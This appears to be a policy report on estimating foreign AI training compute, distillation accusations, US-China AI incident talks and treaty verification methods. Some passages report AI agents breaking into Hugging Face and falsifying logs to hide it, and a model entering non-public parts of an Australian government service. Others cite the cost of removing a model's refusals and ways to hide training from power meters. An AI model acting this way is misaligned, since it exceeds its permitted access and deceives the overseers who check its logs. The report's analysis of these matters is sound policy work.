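Training compute is C = n × s × u × t, where n is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, u is utilisation (the share of that speed the developer gets in practice) and t is the length of the run in seconds. A developer that uses 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold. Manufacturers publish the speed of their chips, but outsiders have to estimate the other three numbers.

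### Counting chips from a satellite

For Epoch AI's November 2026 study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and identified its cooling units. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the servers can draw. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings, but one has far fewer cooling towers, probably too few for AI servers, and Cottier and Bye left it out.

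The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch AI compared this with estimates based on the site's electrical equipment, which were 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 from the backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The three figures agree fairly well for a method that starts with rooftops, with the highest about a third above the lowest.

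The satellite images also helped show which buildings were running. Moving fans leave coloured smears in such images, and one building had what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. By August, three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in a public database, puts their power at 170 megawatts, after adjusting for the share of server racks reportedly occupied in the area (about 76%).

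Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to work out which chips used that power, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. To compare these with American hardware, they converted the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The result was 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

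That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the interval would be only about 12%, so the finding that Horinger is far behind is much more certain than the estimate of 81,000. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it may not be China's largest.

The interval is much wider than the spread between the three power estimates, so much of the uncertainty probably comes from converting power into chips. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, according to figures Xataka cites. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia's chips, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents. It is reasonable to assume that a Huawei site uses Huawei chips, but a data centre that rents space to many companies would be harder to judge.

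Power equipment can also be a misleading guide to computing capacity. At Colossus 2, SpaceX has 89 gas turbines that can deliver about 2.5 gigawatts, but emissions rules will eventually limit it to about 1.24 gigawatts from its own turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. An estimate based on the number of turbines would be about twice what the rules will allow. The article adds that finished buildings may not yet contain chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

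Coverage is limited even where such records are public. When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centres, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

### Counting chips from the factory

Production and import figures can help estimate a whole country's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that two estimates for China, one based on chip supply and the other on chip demand, converged on 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Horinger would be about 3% of that.

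The range looks narrower than the evidence supports. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs. ChinaTalk later put annual 910C output at about 300,000 to 600,000. Even the upper estimate is below SemiAnalysis's 910C figure for 2025, although most analysts expect production to grow.

Hidden purchases make chips harder to count. Much of Huawei's production still uses a stockpile of dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made before controls tightened. An analyst who counted only the output of Chinese factories would have missed them. But counting dies alone can overstate the number of finished AI chips, which also need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the supply of this memory to be Huawei's main constraint until about 2028.

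Imports could change the total more than any of these errors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A national total also doesn't show which lab has the chips, and it leaves out servers Chinese companies rent abroad.

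### How far the errors spread

Some company papers give enough detail to check utilisation. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gives about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, and the parameter and token counts in the report imply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the FLOP by the chip time in seconds gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, or 34% of a peak of 10^15. Most developers don't publish chip-hours, so an outsider might reasonably assume any utilisation from 30% to 50%.

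If the chip count in the opening example is as uncertain as the one at Horinger, the true number could be anywhere from 44,000 to 174,000.

| Assumptions | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 44,000 chips, 30% utilisation, 90 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 174,000 chips, 50% utilisation, 90 days | 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation, 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
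| A quarter of the 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The second and third rows differ almost sevenfold, but both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. If they are independent and the utilisation range is also a 90% interval, the combined interval is roughly 1.3 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of about 4.3. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the training compute of the most notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010, so an estimate this uncertain may not distinguish a run at the frontier from one a year behind it.

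The last two rows are a bigger problem because satellite images can't show how long a run lasted or how many of the chips it used. Epoch AI notes that companies may use an AI data centre for experiments, training or running finished models, and that its buildings may not even be networked together.

Horinger could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in roughly a week if all its chips worked on one job at 40% utilisation. That is about the size of the largest known Chinese runs as of October. At that rate, it could reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Nothing in the images suggests that anyone has done this.

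A lab's computing capacity is more useful for ruling out a training run than for showing that one took place. With 5,000 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a lab could reach only about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If it claimed a run of 10^26 FLOP, it must have trained for much longer, rented more chips or miscalculated. A government worried about secret runs can use the same reasoning to rule out labs with too few chips, provided it knows about all the chips they can use.

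### Working back from the model

The other way to estimate compute is from the finished model, using the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Open weights reveal N but not D. The estimate for Alibaba's model with 95 billion active parameters, about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, assumes 40 trillion tokens. With the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3, the estimate would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Open weights alone therefore don't show which side of the threshold a model like this is on.

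Companies sometimes disclose some details of their training runs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with remarks about computing infrastructure in a leaked transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Outsiders can't work out the training compute from Meituan's figures alone, because they would also need the length of the run, or the number of active parameters and tokens.

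If a developer publishes nothing, an analyst can try to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. The analyst plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a trend line and finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. This is probably the weakest method. If better training techniques cut the compute needed threefold each year, DeepSeek V4 Pro could have matched the eight-month-older GPT-5 with about half the compute, or less if distillation helped. A lab with poor methods might have used more than the trend line suggests, so a score gives neither a reliable minimum nor a reliable maximum.

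These problems carry over into counts of large models. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP, and its projections implied around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its counts cover only models it considers notable. The writer Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in the database. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's, and assigns each model to the country of its main organisation. Counts by country are best read as minimums, because a model with no usable evidence about its compute can't be placed above or below a threshold.

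### What American developers learn from their own customers

American companies have a source of evidence that satellite analysts lack, because Chinese labs use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. US agencies recommend that developers watch for signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

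Such patterns suggest that someone is collecting answers in bulk. It is harder to tell who is doing it, because Chinese companies buy access through proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

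If the accusations are right, American developers could have learned from their logs which skills a Chinese lab was working on before it released the model, but not how many chips the lab used.

The agencies name the models and skills each company targeted, but they don't provide the account records or logs a reader would need to check these claims. They say DeepSeek used a group of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the group includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek updated V3 later, so the agencies may simply have given the wrong period. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have used without evading any controls.

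These problems don't disprove the main accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made the same accusation earlier in the year. But the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records, so the agencies' and companies' accounts may not be independent.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development goes further than the published numbers support. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.1% of the tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot in the later stages of training, especially for reasoning and coding, so distillation could still have been important. Only the Chinese labs could settle the question, by comparing the same model trained with and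 without the American data.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said that companies around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the agencies provided no evidence, which is a fair complaint about the missing records. The ministry's defence of distillation is less convincing, because the agencies accept that the technique is legitimate and object to how the companies got access. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

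### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its firmest evidence is about that use rather than the models' training. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, gave the committees documents and briefings.

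Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash told congressional committees that it had authorised 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. So outsiders can sometimes trace a model's origin without the company's help, though in this case a developer had to investigate.

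Nobody knows how much open-weight models are used in total. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own servers.

The committees' evidence on how Chinese labs train their models is mostly second-hand. They cite the September advisory on distillation and a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs. They present the Forbes claim as reported rather than confirmed. On security, they cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also cite an estimate that it would cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest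 open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The report has 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees also want to extend existing federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

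The case studies quite directly support the proposal to record models' origins, since the committees found that use was hard to track. They give less support to a ban, because the case for one depends on how dangerous the models are in use. Uren calls the committees' treatment of specific risks "a bit handwavy", because they warn of problems that ordinary evaluations might not detect, and any model could have such problems. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

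### Intelligence collection

Very little is public about what intelligence agencies know of foreign AI programmes. The House committees received classified briefings, and the NSA, which collects foreign communications, helped write the distillation advisory. The agencies do not explain their judgement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of Chinese computing power. It is not public whether the government has such an estimate, or whether any agency has detected a Chinese training run before the developer announced the model.

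## What have governments agreed to tell each other?

Governments have agreed to compare how they test AI models, to publish what companies say about their own precautions, and to discuss research on AI risks. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these arrangements requires one government to tell another that a training run is under way, and the only treaty among them exempts most research.

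| Arrangement | Who takes part | What information passes | Binding? | Covers a training run in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU, but not China | Test methods and joint results | No | No |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that choose to answer | Public questionnaires | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts, some of them nominated by governments | A review of the evidence | No | No |
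| UN panel and dialogue | UN members | Scientific summaries and discussion | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | Reports on how each country applies it | Yes, once in force | Generally exempt |
| US-China dialogue and channel | The two governments | Views on risks; incident alerts | No stated legal duty | Not mentioned |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Risks and incidents, as proposed | Undecided | Not specified |

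### The network of testing institutes

The British and American testing bodies belong to a network with counterparts in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with UK AISI as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

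The members' main joint work is testing the same models and comparing results. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, ability in several languages and tendency to invent answers. It was mostly a rehearsal, and it showed that small differences in set-up can change a score. In a later exercise led by Singapore and Japan, members tested two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated grading. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents that might leak data, help with fraud or hack computers. The testers concluded that they had to read the full record of an agent's steps, because the final result might not show what had gone wrong.

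This work makes one country's test results more useful to another. But the models were already available, and member institutes don't have to share what they learn in confidence from a developer before a release. Even the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 took place after Moonshot had launched it.

China has never joined the network, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the first AI safety summit in 2023. It has put more effort into its own organisation. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI. The network's members therefore have no regular forum for comparing test methods with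 China, whose models they most want to understand.

### Questionnaires, expert reports and a treaty

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, through talks called the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting framework based on that code. Companies answer questions on how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them.

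Twenty organisations answered in the first round, in 2025, and roughly three-quarters were based outside the United States. Foreign coverage was weaker than that share suggests, because the largest foreign group was Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, which are not among the leading developers of frontier models. No Chinese lab took part. The questions are about a company's general practices, so a developer can answer all of them without disclosing when it trained a model or how much compute it used.

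The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to limit the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. China is among the governments that nominated advisers. The report gives officials who distrust each other a common set of facts, but the experts can't demand anything from a lab, so they depend on what companies and researchers have disclosed.

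The United Nations has created something similar with a wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel has no power to inspect companies or request their records.

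Unlike the other agreements, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan. A country that ratifies it must report to the other parties on how it applies the convention. The parties also agree to exchange information on AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention exempts national security work. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with those rights, so an ordinary training run would be exempt.

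### The agreement of September 2026

The United States and China have instead tried talking directly, and held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Tsinghua CISS, a research institute in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without another official conversation on AI.

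President Trump and President Xi agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Roytburg reports that the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

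Both governments published the result at the end of the visit. The American text is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses nearly the same wording in the seventh of its eight items.

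The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention any such agreement. This probably matters little, because both texts plainly refer to the same dialogue and channel. It matters more that neither includes a deadline for sending a warning, a penalty for withholding one or a way to check whether a warning is accurate.

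### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the fact sheet gives no definition, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu suggested three possible cases: a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI and a market crash. These would need different responses. A government might want to hide a theft from its rival for as long as possible, but it would have good reason to explain quickly that an attack was an accident.

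Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, were mostly thinking of accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks.

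OpenAI's accidents in 2026 show why a channel could be useful. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. OpenAI also disclosed that a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

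Australia is an American ally and could ask for an explanation. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an American system breaking in and covering its tracks, as an intelligence agency would in an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either capital would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A phone call would not settle the matter, since an attacker could also claim to have had an accident. A warning would be much more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed the break-in and included technical details the victim could check.

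The Australian incident happened during internal training and evaluation, so the channel could carry some information about a model still in development if the model caused trouble outside the lab. Neither government would have anything to report about a training run that went smoothly.

EconoTimes notes that public statements don't establish who would staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert. Triolo expects that it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. Sisson thinks news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. These are different jobs, because an engineer can compare server logs with a counterpart but can't order a military commander to hold back.

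Some people on the Chinese side want much firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, draws on conversations with people close to the talks. It proposes that the two countries first agree on what a major risk is, then decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one side doesn't comply. A person involved on the Chinese side said time had been very short in September and the governments planned to take up the specifics in November. This suggests the gaps are unfinished work, though governments also tend to leave out details they can't agree on.

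### Companies have to tell their own governments first

Triolo argued that the United States and China each need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries can agree on a threshold for telling each other. The US government can't warn the Chinese government about an accident at OpenAI, for example, until OpenAI reports it.

In *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, 李其 and 西蒙·赫德林 (2026) make this the main condition for a working channel. They argue that no leading company in either country currently supplies the information the channel needs. In the United States, federal bills that would require such reports have stalled. Companies have promised to find and fix safety problems under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord sets no deadline and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal body,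 is designing a reporting system. It isn't a regulator, so other measures would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

State laws fill part of the gap, but California can choose whether to pass a report to the federal government. Its usual 15-day reporting deadline is also far too long for a channel meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The 24-hour deadline for life-threatening incidents would be more useful, though it wouldn't cover every break-in at a foreign ministry.

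China requires serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported within four hours. On paper, the Chinese government would therefore learn of a damaging break-in by an escaped Chinese AI agent well before the US government would learn of one by an American agent.

玉渊谭天 also quotes a Californian state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could try out cooperation with China before the federal government does. The idea is more plausible because the state has a reporting law and most of the leading American labs. But a large part of the channel's purpose is to prevent a military misunderstanding, and a state can't speak for the American military.

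### What the Shenzhen meetings produced

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beforehand, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the planned dialogue listed neither subject.

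Xi and Trump announced no working procedure for the channel. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

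American officials announced two more results after returning home. On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had insisted that regulation would help China, so the remark was a real change of tone, but it gave officials nothing to carry out.

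Bessent described the other result on CNBC the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of it, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle, while the second might require only that a general approve the offensive. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted. Both governments put a narrower understanding in writing in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

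The officials' own dialogue was a separate event. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the two governments had confirmed the next round for the 27th and were using their trade talks to prepare for it. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December. The two presidents' next chance to fill in the details is the Group of 20 (G20) summit of large economies, which Trump hosts in Miami in December.

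### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the technology.

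The G20 is a sensible choice because, unlike the testing network and the G7, it includes both the United States and China. The disclosure principle could also give countries such as Australia warnings that would go only to Washington and Beijing under the two-sided channel. But the compact has no agreed text, and it is still undecided whether it would be binding, who would receive the disclosures, and whether a country would have to disclose anything before a model's release.

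The best guide to the American response is Washington's earlier request, reported by Stan, that the G20 not govern AI. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could reduce the compact to a general statement or stop it. China may find the first principle, on human control, easy to accept because Xi already talks about it in similar words. Independent checks would be much harder for Beijing to accept, and perhaps for Washington too.

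### Why they share so little

"When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump explained to reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most estimates based on released models, and said the United States would not slow down. A shorter lead would strengthen his argument for guarding it. Bessent similarly argues that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

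The administration also objects to international rules in principle. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He argued that China is near enough to the frontier to think it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of cooperation.

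Countries outside the AI frontier worry instead that safety measures will be used to deny them technology. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that this must not happen. Roytburg reads the statement as a criticism of American chip controls. A government with this suspicion has little reason to tell the officials who decide on export licences how much computing capacity it has.

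At the same Security Council meeting, the heads of two American labs asked for more openness. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Both men have an interest in the outcome, and Roytburg notes that well-funded companies could most easily meet requirements for extensive testing and verification. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the council that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend their platform against the attack, the models' safeguards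 blocked them, so they used an open model from China.

Trump's argument is persuasive for information that would help a rival build a better model, such as training methods or details of a current training run, but much weaker for incident alerts. If Washington tells Beijing that an agent has escaped, which servers it reached and how to shut it out, Beijing learns that the agent can hack, which the owners of those servers would probably discover anyway. Some details could still be sensitive, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect them.

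A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping framework unrealistic but recommends narrow exchanges, including shared terminology and joint or parallel exercises. Officials could rehearse a fictional accident involving a fictional model to learn who would answer the phone and what that person would need to hear before believing the report.

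## How could countries check each other's training runs?

If two rival countries agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, inspectors could probably check a declared run in a known data centre without seeing the model. They would use equipment that engineers are now testing on a small scale. Finding a secret data centre is harder, and will get more difficult as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips.

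*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the think tank RAND, gives the fullest account of the problem. It adapts a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear inspections. Each country declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors must then check that the declared clusters did what the country claims and no other substantial work, and that no large cluster is missing from the declaration. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so most university clusters and home computers are excluded.

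A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are less likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a false record in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheating government would face about a 30% chance of being caught. Better equipment in the declared data centres would do very little to raise that chance.

### Six layers of checks

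Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. A full version of each could in principle cover both declared and hidden clusters.

| Layer | What it observes | What it assumes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip runs | Nobody has tampered with the chip or its design | Early versions exist, but a state could probably get around them |
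| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a building | The taps catch nearly all the traffic | Small pilots |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical signs | Declared work explains nearly all the activity | Research and first tests |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Someone involved is willing and able to report | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees' answers and contradictions between them | A large group can't lie consistently | Could start soon |
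| National intelligence | Communications, computers and human sources | Agencies can reach the right people or systems | Agencies exist, but their reach is secret |

Chips could provide the most direct evidence. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for each training job stating which code and data produced which model. UK AISI has used related features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

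The inspected country owns the chips, and American inspectors checking Huawei chips would also have to trust a Chinese designer and a Chinese factory. The record of chip security features is not encouraging. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

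Network taps avoid part of this problem because they are separate devices, which both countries can take apart and examine. The strongest kind would read the traffic between individual chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment next to them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping the data centre's connection to the outside world instead. Passive splitters would copy the light in the optical fibres, and the country being checked would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

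A working treaty system would need much more than a demonstration. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, lists open questions about network taps inside a cluster, including whether the signal stays strong enough after the split and whether factories could make enough taps that can handle the traffic. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s.

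Countries could check for training with analog sensors such as power meters, which don't read any data. When thousands of chips train a model in step, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter can detect this rhythm in a data centre whose operator claims to run only finished models. The most successful attempt to hide the training nearly doubled the compute needed, and the meter still usually detected the training within a day.

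Sensors are less suited to exact accounting. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the inspectors' estimate had a 5% margin of error, they could miss about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what DeepSeek used for the main training run of V3.

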